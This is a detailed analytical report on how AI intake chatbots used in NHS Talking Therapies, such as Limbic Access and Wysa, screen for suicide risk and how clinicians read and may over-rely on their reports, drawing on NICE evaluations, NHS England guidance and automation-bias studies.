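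A service can lower the threshold to miss fewer people, or raise it if it gets more flags than it can handle. The table shows how the results would change with the threshold if the test gave each person a score, and the scores of people in danger and people not in danger formed two bell curves of the same width.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are true |
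|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 97% | 120 | 80 | 294 | 29% |
| Starting point | 80% | 90% | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 180 | 20 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Very low | 95% | 68% | 190 | 10 | 3,136 | 6% |

Each step down in the threshold catches fewer extra people than the one before and adds more false alarms for each of them. Going from the high threshold to the starting point catches 40 more people, with 17 extra false alarms for each. The next step adds 49 false alarms for each extra person caught, and the last step adds 118.

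False alarms take time that staff could spend on other patients. If every flag leads to a 20-minute phone call, the starting point requires 380 hours of calls a year, about 20 weeks of one PWP's time with patients. The low threshold would require 713 hours. A service that chose it without adding staff hours would probably take longer to reach everyone flagged, including the 180 who needed the call.

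The 80% in this example is generous. At Simon and colleagues' 61%, the chatbot would miss 78 people out of 200, even at the lowest threshold item 9 allows. That threshold can also produce many flags. In *Development and validation of the SuPr-10 questionnaire for suicidality assessment*, 49.8% of about 520 primary care patients with depressive symptoms gave an answer other than "not at all". At that rate, 10,000 referrals would produce nearly 5,000 flags. The true number would probably be lower, since many people come to NHS Talking Therapies with anxiety and little depression, but a service that phoned everyone flagged would still be doing a full risk assessment of a large part of its waiting list.

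The 2% rate of acute danger is also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. In Simon and colleagues' data, about one questionnaire in 1,000 was followed by a recorded suicide attempt within 30 days. If "in danger" meant having a recorded attempt within 30 days, only about 10 of the 10,000 people would qualify. The flag would catch eight of them and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

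### The risk level and the official advice

Predictions this poor are a large part of why official advice in England is now against sorting people by suicide risk. Under NICE's self-harm guideline, NG225, published in September 2022, staff should not use risk assessment tools and scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide whom to treat or discharge. They should instead concentrate on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Mental health professionals should also write a risk formulation, an account of what makes this person more or less likely to come to harm.

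NG225 covers people who have self-harmed, and many people who refer themselves for worry or panic never have. NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, has no such limit. It applies to every mental health practitioner in England, and NHS England expects all the services it commissions to adopt it. The guidance calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable", tells practitioners not to describe anybody as low, medium or high risk, and asks organisations to move their electronic records away from such categories. The Royal College of Psychiatrists welcomed the change. Its patient safety lead, Jeya Balakrishna, who contributed to the guidance, described tick-box risk assessments as ineffective and outdated (RCPsych, 2025).

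The risk level in Limbic's report is hard to reconcile with this. NICE's product description mentions "risk levels" without listing them, so they may not be low, medium and high. But the NHS Innovation Accelerator describes the software as using deep learning to "stratify risk patients", which is close to the practice that NHS England rejects. That description is promotional and seems to be a few years old, since it credits Limbic with 150,000 referrals, far fewer than the company now claims. Limbic may have changed the feature since then, or the Accelerator may have described it loosely.

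The label might also mean something more defensible, such as "phone this person today". That would be similar to NHS England's advice that practitioners tell colleagues how concerned they are and over what period, for example that they are very concerned about someone's safety today. The evidence on item 9 doesn't support a label that predicts, from a questionnaire, that someone is unlikely to die by suicide.

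How services respond to people with the lowest label matters most. If staff phone the flagged people first and then assess everyone with equal care, the label mainly affects the order of the calls. If staff turn people away because of a low label, or cut short the conversation about suicide because the report looks reassuring, they are using the label in a way that NICE and NHS England have both tried to stop.

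Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that the official advice goes further than the evidence. They point out that the NICE recommendations on risk tools rest on a review of only two studies. Both compared how well different kinds of staff predicted repeated self-harm, and neither tested whether using a tool helps or harms patients. The NICE committee said it relied mainly on its own expertise and experience. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also call it poor practice that NHS England extended the advice to everyone without a new evidence review. Fazel has an interest in the matter because he helped develop several risk prediction tools, as the article declares.

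NHS England's main argument against risk ratings, given in its manual, is that clinicians had rated four in five of the patients who died by suicide as low risk. This shows that the ratings miss most deaths, but not that they contain no information. If clinicians rate 95% of patients as low risk and 80% of the deaths occur in that group, the other 5% of patients account for 20% of the deaths, so their risk is nearly five times that of the low-risk group. Item 9 of the PHQ-9 shows the same pattern. An answer of "nearly every day" indicates higher risk, but an answer of "not at all" is weak reassurance.

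But Seyedsalehi and Fazel's argument gives little support to a chatbot's risk level, because they say that services shouldn't use prediction tools until researchers have validated them in new patients and carefully measured their effects on clinical decisions, patients and costs. Limbic or an NHS service would have to publish that kind of evidence to defend the risk level on these grounds. The 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense favours routine screening with validated tools, but it treats the effect of prediction models on suicide rates as an open question.

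### Why ask everyone anyway

There are still good reasons for a chatbot to ask about suicide. According to Mircea and colleagues, people who come through a GP or by telephone usually arrive with brief, unstructured notes and little standard information about risk. Whether anybody has asked them about suicide depends on who took the call or wrote the letter. A chatbot asks everyone who completes the clinical part, in the same words, whereas a person might skip the question because it feels awkward or the call is running late. According to NHS England's guidance, talking openly about suicide doesn't put the idea into somebody's head and often brings relief. However, the guidance describes a conversation with a practitioner, and filling in a form on a website late at night may not have the same effect.

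The service will ask item 9 during treatment anyway, but the chatbot gets the answer before the wait instead of after it. Based on Simon and colleagues' figures, it would identify about six in ten of the people who attempt suicide in the next month, none of whom would be identified from a letter that doesn't mention suicide.

Research hasn't yet established that universal screening saves lives. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, found too little evidence to recommend for or against asking every patient about suicidal thoughts. Healio's *Common depression screening tool better than expected for identifying suicidal ideation* (2023) reports on a study prompted by that finding, in which 2,475 military personnel, retirees and family members filled in several screening questionnaires during routine visits to six American military clinics. The PHQ, a depression questionnaire,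 identified suicidal thoughts better than expected. But it is easier to identify people who have suicidal thoughts than people who will act on them, so this result is weak evidence of how many attempts a service would prevent.

How staff respond to an answer probably matters more than which question the chatbot asks. *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality*, a quality improvement study in primary care, describes item 9 as having limited use for measuring suicide risk unless a clinic combines it with a proper suicide risk assessment and a suitable clinical response. Similarly, NHS England accepts specific questions about suicidal thoughts, intent and plans as long as they form part of a broader conversation. For people who come through a chatbot, that conversation is the clinical assessment, whether or not the chatbot flagged their referral.

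## What the clinician receives and when it is read

The clinician can open the chatbot's report in the electronic patient record before the clinical assessment. Wysa sends a summary with any risk flags, and the summary's contents vary with each service's settings. Limbic Access produces a standard report, which Mircea and colleagues, the Limbic team, describe in some detail.

### The order of the Limbic report

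The report gives its information in this order:

1. a label marking it as a Limbic referral
2. the person's risk level
3. the primary and secondary problems that the software considers most likely
4. what the person hopes to get from support
5. the conditions for which their symptoms pass the clinical cut-off
6. the condition the person named as their own main concern
7. contact details and demographic information

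It also contains the questionnaire scores. Mircea and colleagues describe the scores between the person's main concern and the contact details, but don't say exactly where the scores appear.

Putting the risk level near the top makes sense because a clinician who reads only the first few lines will still see a warning. But it also means clinicians read two of the software's conclusions, the risk level and the likely problems, before any of the answers behind them. The person's own view of what is wrong comes three places after the software's view.

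Suppose a man names panic attacks as his main concern and the software lists depression first. A PWP who has just read "depression" may treat the panic attacks as part of it. If the PWP reads the man's answer first, they might instead see the software's suggestion as a disagreement to sort out with him.

It is also unclear how much of the person's own writing reaches the clinician. NICE lists "clinical notes" among the report's contents, but the Limbic team's description doesn't mention the typed account. The software searches that account for signs of danger, and a clinician who has only the risk level can't notice a phrase that the software misread.

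The worry among NICE's experts that the software may select what the clinician sees has some basis, because the Limbic report lists only two likely problems and includes extra questionnaire scores only for the disorders the model selected for further questions. But NICE's account of the concern gives no case where this led to a wrong diagnosis.

The report has to leave some information out. The scoping document for NICE's assessment warns against overwhelming clinicians with irrelevant data. A GP's letter usually contains much less, but when a letter is only two lines long, the clinician knows to ask about everything else. Gaps are easier to overlook in a report with scores, cut-offs and likely problems, because it looks thorough.

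The EAG advised NICE that services may need to train staff to interpret the output, so that the problems it suggests don't influence them too much. Limbic typically offers three one-hour training sessions but says staff don't need training to use the product safely. Wysa says its product requires no more than 30 minutes of training. Staff can probably learn to navigate a report in that time, but learning when to doubt it is harder.

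### Who reads the referral first

Whether anyone reads the report while the person waits depends on how the service screens its referrals. The EAG consulted eight experts for NICE and gave three examples of current practice, but did not estimate how common each one is. The last two columns of this table are inferences from the EAG's descriptions.

| How the service screens referrals | Who sees a risk flag first | What happens to a referral with no flag |
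|---|---|---|
| Staff invite the person to book, and the clinician checks risk, eligibility and suitability at the assessment | The assessing clinician, unless a crisis alert reaches somebody sooner | Possibly nobody reads it until the appointment |
| An administrator checks eligibility and suitability, and passes any red flags to a health professional | The administrator | The person books an assessment, and no clinician need read the referral before then |
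| A health professional checks the risk, eligibility and suitability of every referral | The health professional | A clinician reads it, and the person then books and waits |

The EAG also says that services always prioritise assessing risk, and that a health professional contacts anyone whose referral raises concern. This is hard to reconcile with services that leave the risk check until the assessment, unless something else alerts them to urgent referrals. Limbic's crisis alert could do that, but only for acute danger. Someone whose report shows a raised risk level but who triggers no crisis alert could wait as long as everyone else.

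Where an administrator does the screening, the software's flag largely determines which referrals a clinician reads before the appointment. This is better than expecting an administrator to spot danger in a GP's letter. But if the software misses someone at risk, only the administrator, who has no clinical training, is in a position to notice before the appointment.

A health professional who reads every referral has a better chance of noticing something the person didn't tell the chatbot. One expert told the EAG that triage clinicians in their service cross-check referrals against SystmOne, an electronic patient record system. The record might show an unmentioned past suicide attempt. The same expert reported that the software had directed 664 people elsewhere since its launch, out of 3,301 referrals (about one in five), which saved clinicians from checking them. Presumably, clinicians didn't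 check those people's records in SystmOne either.

Among 433 respondents to a public NICE questionnaire, 64% had waited less than three months for an assessment, 27% between three and 12 months, and 10% more than a year. While they waited, 77% received no support. These waits are much longer than the 22-day average that the NHS Innovation Accelerator gives. The respondents chose to take part, may have been remembering referrals from years ago, and mostly hadn't used one of the chatbots, so their answers are a poor guide to the typical wait. But they show that an unread referral can become badly out of date.

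According to the EAG's report for NICE, the service should collect the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 again if the assessment takes place more than two weeks after the person filled them in. With an average wait of 22 days, that should apply to many people, who would then answer item 9 a second time. This helps only from the day they complete it, so repeating the questionnaires on the day of the appointment doesn't help during the wait.

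### How long clinicians spend on the report

The only measured reading time comes from Limbic, which recorded how long 38 clinicians spent on referral information in its browser extension between November 2024 and January 2025. The company reported a time of 1 minute 53 seconds, plus or minus 1 minute 47 seconds, to NICE's assessors. It didn't know whether the clinicians were reading before or during the assessment.

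If the second figure is a standard deviation, as this notation usually means, reading times varied widely. Since reading times can't be negative, such a wide spread around such a short average suggests that many clinicians spent well under two minutes and a few spent much longer.

Limbic says it can use the figure to infer the total time clinicians spend reviewing the information it collects. That may be too confident, because some clinicians may also have read the report in the patient record, which the extension might not have timed, and others may have left the extension open while doing something else. Clinicians who use the extension may also differ from those who don't.

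The experts who answered the EAG's questionnaire for NICE gave longer estimates. One said that reviewing a referral took three minutes without Limbic Access and five with it. The longer time with Limbic Access is plausible because there is more to read. Two others said that without a digital front door a review could take at least 10 minutes, and longer if there seemed to be a risk. These are recollections from three people in different services, and they may include tasks such as checking eligibility. Any extra reading time offsets part of the 12.7 minutes per assessment that Limbic's study found the tool saves, so the EAG considers the net saving unknown.

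An adult reading about 240 words a minute would read roughly 450 words in 1 minute 53 seconds, which is enough to read a short report once. The clinician can note the risk level, check whether the suggested problems fit the scores, and see whether the person named a different main concern. A mismatch gives the clinician something to ask about.

In two minutes, a clinician can compare one part of the report with another, but can't look through old notes, ring the GP or ask a colleague about an earlier referral. If, out of shame, the person denied having suicidal thoughts, the whole report may be consistent and wrong. In five minutes the clinician might find a previous assessment in the record, and in 10 they could read it properly.

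Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 PWPs, who carried out an average of 8.5 assessments a week. At Limbic's average reading time, each would spend 16 minutes a week reading. At 10 minutes per referral, each would spend 85 minutes, which a busy service may be reluctant to set aside.

The PWPs rated how easy they found seven assessment tasks, including assessing risk, with and without the chatbot's information. The average rating was 4.6 out of 6 with it and 4.0 without it. Most of the difference came from feeling better prepared and finding it easier to finish on time. Feeling prepared could mean that a PWP knows what to ask about, or that they see less need to ask. The survey doesn't distinguish between these. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no objective measure of how accurate the assessments were.

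### Shorter appointments, and treatment without one

The EAG told NICE that initial assessments generally last 45 to 60 minutes and are often done by telephone. Between October 2023 and June 2024, one service used answers collected by Wysa to decide the type and length of assessment to offer. This service booked 91% of people who completed the clinical questions into 30-minute assessments instead of 60-minute ones.

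Wysa reported this practice in only one of its 28 services. The figure also describes bookings, not the length of the conversations. The EAG noted that some of these people may have had longer or additional assessments. Wysa's preliminary data, however, suggest fewer second triage appointments than among similar people who used an ordinary online form.

Cutting the assessment from an hour to half an hour removes 30 minutes, but Wysa estimates that its software saves an average of 16 to 21 minutes per assessment. By that estimate, the clinician loses 9 to 14 minutes that the software hasn't replaced. The hour may have included some slack or time for writing notes, in which case the conversation would be shortened by less.

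The service also used people's answers to set the length of the appointment at which a clinician could check them. People who played down their problems to the chatbot may have been more likely to get a short appointment, although they most needed a long one.

The clinical experts told NICE's committee that services would use the time saved for better conversations and wouldn't reduce face-to-face time. They argued that this would help clinicians identify problems, give people hope and start engaging them in treatment. The 30-minute bookings show that at least one service made a different choice.

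The EAG's questionnaire only modestly supports the experts' claim. All five respondents agreed that a digital front door left clinicians better informed before the assessment. Two agreed that clinicians then spent more time focusing on the patient, one disagreed and two chose the middle answer. In a survey of five clinicians that Wysa submitted to NICE, two said they had more time to concentrate on the person's problems, and one said it was helpful not to have to ask the mandatory questions. If those included the questions about suicide, the clinician was relying on what the person had typed.

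Shorter appointments could still benefit patients. The EAG noted that a service could use the time saved to do more assessments and shorten the wait. For somebody whose condition is getting worse, 30 minutes with a clinician next week may be safer than an hour in two months. The service could defend the shorter appointments more easily if it had shown that people waited less and that clinicians found as much risk in 30 minutes as they had in 60.

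Some people start treatment without a clinician assessing them. NICE's December 2024 scope says that digital tools in some areas were letting people go straight into digitally enabled therapy (treatment delivered largely online), and that this breaks the manual's rule that a clinician must assess everyone. NICE didn't name the areas or the tools, so this may not involve Limbic Access or Wysa. Where it happens, the only questions a person is asked about suicide before treatment begins may come from an online form or chatbot.

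### What re-examining risk involves

To re-examine risk, a clinician has to ask the person, because the report contains only what the person was willing to type on the day of the referral. The EAG's outline of the assessment for NICE begins with "verification of referral information", which a clinician could do in two very different ways.

A clinician who has read the intake report can check an answer about suicidal thoughts in two ways. One is to say, "You put 'not at all' for thoughts of hurting yourself. Is that still right?" The easiest reply is yes. The other is to ask how bad things have been and whether the person has thought about ending their life, then compare the reply with the report. If someone typed "several days" and now says "never", the clinician can ask what has changed. The person may feel better, or may be afraid of what will happen if they admit it again.

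NHS England's 2025 guidance on suicide and NICE's self-harm guideline, NG225, both favour a conversation like the second, leading to a shared understanding of the person's situation and a plan for keeping them safe. For a person who came through a chatbot, that conversation has to cover at least the following:

- **Thoughts.** Item 9 doesn't separate wishing to be dead from thinking about hurting oneself. The clinician needs to find out which it is, when the thoughts began, and whether they have become stronger during the wait.
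- **Plans and intent.** The clinician asks whether the person has considered how or when they would do it, has made any preparations, and intends to act, and whether they have tried before. A clear plan or intent means referring the person to a more specialist service.
- **Means.** The clinician asks whether the person can get hold of what they would use, such as medicines stored at home. NG225 says that a safety plan should include working with the person to remove or restrict lethal means. This can help people without a plan too, since suicidal impulses can arise within minutes.
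- **Protection.** The clinician asks who the person can call, what has helped before and what makes them want to stay alive. These things can change during the wait, for example if a relationship ends, and having them doesn't cancel out a plan.

The clinician then writes the safety plan with the person, even if the risk level in the report is reassuring.

The same appointment must also cover the rest of the clinical assessment, from the history of the problem to the treatment goals. A clinician with 30 minutes for all this has an obvious reason to skip a question that the report seems to have answered already. But having the questionnaire scores in advance also saves time that the clinician could spend on the questions above.

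According to the EAG's report for NICE, clinicians may discuss a referral with a senior colleague before deciding on treatment, and sometimes a second assessment is necessary. The colleague will be better able to check the software if the PWP describes what the person said before mentioning what the chatbot's report suggested.

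## Do clinicians re-examine the chatbot's suggestions or accept them?

A PWP reads "depression" near the top of a chatbot's report, hears the patient describe low mood and poor sleep, and records depression. If the chatbot was right, this is quick, competent work. But the record would look the same if the low mood began after an assault, in which case the PWP has probably missed PTSD.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong suggestion as this PWP did, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Errors of omission are the bigger worry with suicide. A false alarm usually leads only to a phone call or a few extra questions. When the software misses someone at risk, the clinician starts the assessment with a reassuring report and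 may ask about suicide only briefly.

Limbic wants clinicians to start from its chatbot's report. According to the EAG's report for NICE, the company said that assessments should move away from collecting data, starting with "what's brought you here today?", and towards testing hypotheses and distinguishing between similar conditions. It added that clinicians would have to change how they work.

Treating the chatbot's suggestion as a hypothesis can be a good way to run an assessment, but only if the clinician asks questions that could prove it wrong. If the software suggests panic disorder, "Do you get panic attacks?" is a poor test, because many people with social anxiety or PTSD would also answer yes. A clinician who asks only that question will still feel that they have checked the suggestion. Asking where the last attack happened, and what the person was afraid of at the time, could separate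 the three conditions.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

When clinicians often agree with the software, it can mean that the software is good, that they aren't checking it, or both. Suppose the software suggests the right main problem for 93 of 100 patients, roughly the score Limbic reports for its model's top two choices, and three teams use it in different ways.

| Team | Agreement with the software | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions rejected | Patients with the right problem recorded |
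|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 of 7 | 0 of 93 | 93 |
| Checks carefully | 95% | 5 of 7 | 0 of 93 | 98 |
| Rejects five suggestions on a hunch | 95% | 0 of 7 | 5 of 93 | 88 |

The last two teams override the software equally often, but one gets 10 more patients right. The careful team agrees with the software only five percentage points less often than the team that checks nothing, so a manager could easily overlook the difference between them.

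To measure automation bias, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong and what clinicians did with them. They also need a comparison group that saw no suggestions, because clinicians would make some of the same mistakes unaided. In the cleanest design, researchers give one group deliberately wrong suggestions and the other group none, then count the extra errors in the first group.

In routine care, someone would have to establish the right answer separately. NICE's clinical experts proposed comparing the diagnostic codes that clinicians record with those from an internationally recognised "gold standard" assessment, which would measure accuracy. Splitting the results by whether the software was right would also measure automation bias. A service would first have to define an accurate assessment, because the experts who advised the EAG couldn't offer a clear definition.

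### Limbic's test with 40 clinicians

Limbic ran an experiment on wrong output as part of a 2022 usability study, a final check on the design of a new version of Limbic Access. The EAG summarises the experiment in its report for NICE. The participants were 40 mental health clinicians who screen new referrals every day.

The clinicians trained on the software, practised reading its reports and took a quiz, with more training for anyone who needed it. Limbic then showed them 40 example referrals taken from an earlier version of the product. Each included an ADSM, an extra questionnaire for a specific anxiety disorder. The software had chosen the correct ADSM in 20 referrals and an incorrect one in the other 20. Clinicians named the patient's main problem and the two most likely problems, with and without the ADSM information, and Limbic compared their answers with the patient's actual diagnosis.

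The table shows how many percentage points the ADSM information added to clinicians' accuracy. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the information had no effect.

| Referrals | Main problem | Two likeliest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ADSM (20) | +9.1 (p = 0.0004) | +3.5 (p = 0.26) |
| Incorrect ADSM (20) | −2.2 (p = 0.23) | +0.5 (p = 0.87) |
| All 40 | +4.4 (p = 0.021) | +1.8 (p = 0.37) |

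Limbic concluded that the extra information doesn't bias clinicians "even when the algorithm is incorrect". The EAG's main text describes all the results for the main problem as statistically significant, but the result for incorrect ADSMs, which matters most here, was not. The reported average gain of 4.4 is also slightly inconsistent with the gains of 9.1 and −2.2 in two equal halves, which should average about 3.5.

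The gain from correct ADSMs is good evidence that the questionnaires help. It also shows that the software's output changes clinicians' minds, so the effect of wrong output is worth testing.

The result for incorrect ADSMs is less reassuring than Limbic's conclusion suggests, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The p-values for the main problem, in both the correct and the incorrect halves, match a test that compares each clinician with themselves. If Limbic used that test, the average effect of an incorrect ADSM could plausibly range from a loss of about six points to a gain of about one and a half.

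This range reflects uncertainty about clinicians but not about patients. Every clinician saw the same 20 mistakes, and other mistakes by the software might be more or less misleading. The average loss could also come mostly from one mistake. For example, the loss over the 20 referrals would be 2.2 points if the wrong questionnaire misled 44% of clinicians about one patient and made no difference for the other 19.

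The number of cases limits what a test can detect. The table shows this for a hypothetical service that checks one decision on each of 20 referrals where the software was right and 20 where it was wrong. It gives the chance of finding a statistically significant fall in accuracy in the second group if true accuracy in the first is 80%.

| True accuracy when the software is wrong | Chance of detecting the fall with 20 cases per group | Cases per group needed for an 80% chance |
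|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | about 290 |
| 60% | 29% | about 80 |
| 40% | 76% | about 22 |

If the share of correct decisions fell from 80% to 60%, this service would miss the change seven times out of ten. Limbic's test was more likely to catch such a fall because 40 people judged the referrals, but adding clinicians doesn't increase the number of patients.

Choosing the wrong questionnaire is also a mild kind of wrong advice. Someone with PTSD who fills in a social anxiety questionnaire may well score low, which correctly indicates that social anxiety isn't the main problem. The harm is that nobody asked about trauma. A report that names the wrong problem is more likely to mislead, and the current product's reports do name likely problems. The EAG's summary doesn't mention the 40 clinicians seeing a report that named the wrong problem.

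The test conditions were also unusually favourable, because the clinicians had just finished their training and had no patient waiting. The EAG couldn't tell how Limbic chose them and warned of possible selection bias. However, the test used written referrals, whereas a real patient can correct the clinician, so clinicians could do better or worse in practice.

The results still favour the software overall for diagnosis. If the gains and losses in the test held in routine use, and the software picked a right questionnaire 92% or 93% of the time, clinicians' accuracy would rise by about eight points on average. Even if every wrong questionnaire lowered accuracy by six points, the average would barely change, because there would be so few of them. A service could reasonably accept those occasional losses in diagnosis, since a therapist can correct the diagnostic code later.

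The same reasoning doesn't work for suicide risk, which the test didn't measure. Correctly flagging most people doesn't help someone whose danger went unnoticed because the report was reassuring.

Researchers could test whether clinicians re-examine the chatbot's findings on suicide risk by having actors play patients who have a suicide plan but told the chatbot they had no suicidal thoughts. Half the clinicians would see the chatbot's reassuring report, and half would see only a name and contact details. The researchers would count how many in each group discovered the plan. If 90% discovered it without the report and 80% with it, the study would need about 195 assessments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

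### What staff leave out

Some of the most direct evidence on risk is a handful of comments from staff at Mind Matters, an NHS Talking Therapies service run by Surrey and Borders Partnership. The service surveyed them in 2021 and 2022 as part of its evaluation of Limbic Access. The EAG's report for NICE reproduces some of their answers but doesn't give the number of people who replied.

Some staff were still checking everything. One wrote in 2021 that the chatbot made no difference because the wait was so long that they had to ask all the usual questions again. Another said it was helpful that the chatbot had identified risk, recreational drug use and caring responsibilities, but that this saved no time because they then had to assess each one. The same person suggested that it would save time when it "highlights the absence of risk".

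Other staff asked fewer questions. In 2022 one PWP wrote that the chatbot covered the screening questions, so if the answers raised no concerns "there isn't the need to ask those additional questions". Another could ask fewer questions unless the chatbot's information was incomplete. A third used the report to decide which details to clarify, instead of asking everything.

Skipping a question about somebody's GP or marital status does little harm. It is unclear from the comments whether clinicians ever skipped questions about suicide. But a clinician who saves time by skipping questions whenever the report shows no risk may miss the same people the software misses. In Simon and colleagues' American data, 39% of suicide attempts within a month followed an answer of "not at all" to item 9.

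Limbic says its software contained no machine learning until 2023, so these PWPs were relying on what patients had typed rather than deferring to a model. They could do the same with a well-designed web form, though the chatbot's apparent intelligence might increase their reliance.

### What 131 practitioners reported

The largest study of clinicians who use Limbic Access is a 2026 survey by Mircea and colleagues from the Limbic team. Between April 2024 and April 2025, they invited PWPs in nine services to take part during routine team meetings and offered a prize draw for a £10 voucher. Of the 146 who joined, they excluded two who had done no assessments in the past 30 days and 13 who had worked only with the chatbot's information or only without it. The remaining 131 could compare assessments with and without that information from recent experience. More than 90% had been in post for less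 than five years.

The PWPs rated how they felt about assessments with the chatbot's report, then about assessments without it. On a scale from 0 to 6, average wellbeing was 4.7 with the report and 3.8 without, a large difference by the usual standards. Mental load was 3.5 with it and 3.9 without. The difference in how easy they found their tasks was smaller.

The paper shows the rating for assessing risk only in a chart and doesn't discuss it separately, so risk assessment presumably contributed less to the overall difference in ease than preparation and timekeeping did. The team has made the data public, so other researchers can check this. Even a higher rating wouldn't prove much, because assessing risk also gets easier if clinicians ask fewer questions.

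The detailed results for mental load are similarly ambiguous. PWPs found assessments with the report less mentally demanding and less rushed, and felt less stressed or irritated. They didn't report feeling significantly more successful or working significantly less hard. The paper's discussion lists effort among the improvements, which its results don't support.

All three differences were larger among PWPs who had the chatbot's report for a greater share of their assessments. Mircea and colleagues interpret the survey as a sign that better information reduces uncertainty and strain. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that PWPs who frequently use the reports have learned how to prepare from them.

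But a clinician who relied on the report too much would also feel calmer, find the work less demanding and finish on time. Reliance would probably grow with use, because after 50 reports that seemed right, checking the 51st feels like a waste of effort, even though some of the 50 may have been wrong without anyone noticing. The survey didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show which interpretation is right. The researchers suggest that future studies track time and analyze transcripts. Transcripts would be particularly useful because they would show whether clinicians asked about suicide differently after reading a reassuring report.

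Clinicians' experience might have helped to distinguish help from dependence, since newer clinicians have less judgement of their own to weigh against the software's suggestions. The gain in ease was somewhat smaller for those who had been in post longer, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Mircea and colleagues conclude that the benefits were similar at all levels of experience. The data are also compatible with a noticeably larger effect on new staff, which could mean more help or more dependence.

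The results also call for caution because patients weren't assigned at random, so people who used the chatbot may have been easier to assess than those who came through a GP or specialist team. All respondents answered about the chatbot first and knew that the survey was comparing it with other methods. The journal article is more careful than the same team's writing on Limbic's website, where *AI-driven Mental Health Decision Support Enhances Clinician Resilience and Preparedness* (2026) presents the associations as effects, claiming that Limbic Access "improves clinician wellbeing".

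### Experiments with wrong advice

Independent researchers have tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice on mental health decisions, though not with intake chatbots. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants to choose treatments for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a recommendation they believed came from a machine learning model. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of expert psychopharmacologists.

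The recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians were significantly less accurate than when they chose unaided. The researchers concluded that explanations aren't enough to prevent over-reliance.

Limbic Access gives a reason for each diagnosis it suggests, such as a score above a threshold. The reason lets a careful clinician check the suggestion, but it can also make a wrong suggestion more convincing. For example, the score may be accurate but reflect a secondary problem.

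*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared two forms of advice, an instruction and a plain flag. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, their choices didn't depend on the man's race or religion.

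Some participants then got advice from a deliberately biased algorithm. When it recommended an action, both clinicians and non-clinicians followed its recommendations and called the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When it only flagged a risk of violence and left the decision to them, their choices stayed unbiased. The algorithm made the same errors in both versions, so the difference came from how the advice was worded.

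Limbic's report contains both kinds of advice, instructions and flags. A named primary problem is close to an instruction, because a clinician can copy it straight into the record. A risk level is probably somewhere in between, since "high" or "low" is already a judgement about the person. A plain flag, such as "answered 'several days' to the question about being better off dead or self-harm", would alert the clinician and leave the interpretation to them. Wysa's output is closer to a flag because it doesn't suggest a diagnosis.

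However, if people can easily ignore a plain flag when it is wrong, they may also ignore it when it is right. The crisis-call experiment tested whether people resisted bad advice, so it doesn't show how well a flag would work when someone really is in danger. For coding a patient's main problem, where a mistake can lead to the wrong treatment but can be reversed, advice that is easy to reject seems better. For acute danger, a service might reasonably prefer a firm instruction to phone the person that day, even if this leads to some unnecessary calls.

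Neither kind of wording helps when there is no flag. Participants in the crisis-call experiment reacted to a visible warning, but a clinician whose patient denied suicidal thoughts sees no warning and is reassured by its absence. A service could counter this by adding a fixed line to every unflagged report, stating that the person has answered a screening question but nobody has assessed their risk yet. Clinicians would probably stop noticing a line that appears every time, though.

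Both experiments used written cases, and the participants had nothing at stake. A PWP talking to a real person has more chances to notice that something is wrong. But they also have a waiting list and a fixed appointment time, which give them more reason to accept a plausible suggestion.

### Override rates

An override is a clinician's recorded decision to depart from the software's suggestion. The EAG's summary of the evidence on Limbic Access and Wysa does not report how often clinicians at any service overrode suggestions about risk or severity. NICE asked the EAG to consider outcomes including the accuracy of the assessment, completion rates, time and staff opinion, but not how often clinicians disagree with the software.

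NICE's committee nevertheless relied on clinicians' independence when it judged the products to be low risk, partly because the software informs the healthcare professional and doesn't make a clinical judgement on its own. The committee also said the technologies' effect on clinical decision making was unclear, and asked for studies comparing people referred through them with people referred in other ways.

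Services could use data they already hold to count how often clinicians override the suggested main problem. They would compare the suggestions in the patient record with the problem descriptor the clinician enters later, which requires no extra work from staff. This would still give an agreement rate, with the weakness described above, unless someone independently checked a sample of the cases. Limbic's randomised trial, which compares the software with and without the model, lists changes in diagnosis among its main outcomes. The trial could show whether clinicians revise their first diagnosis less often when the model has suggested it. Fewer revisions could mean that the first diagnosis was right, or that nobody questioned it.

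Clinicians don't override a PHQ-9 score, because it is the sum of the person's answers, so their disagreements about severity are harder to count. They may judge that somebody is more unwell than the score indicates and offer more intensive treatment than it would normally lead to. A service could count these decisions by comparing the score at referral with the treatment the clinician chose.

Clinicians who follow NHS England's guidance don't assign a risk level, so a service can't automatically compare their judgment of risk with the software's. It would be more useful to count the people whose referral had no flag but who told the clinician about current suicidal thoughts, a plan or intent. That count depends on clinicians asking, though. If it were close to zero, the software might be missing very few people, or clinicians might have stopped asking those it hadn't flagged. To find out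 which, the service could have a second clinician, who hasn't seen the report, ask a random sample of unflagged patients about suicide.

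## What the service evaluations found on access, time and recovery

Evaluations of these chatbots have mostly measured how many people refer themselves, how long assessments take and how many patients recover. By March 2025 the EAG had found 13 sets of relevant evidence for NICE, ten on Limbic Access and three on Wysa. Only two had been peer reviewed, and Limbic staff led both.

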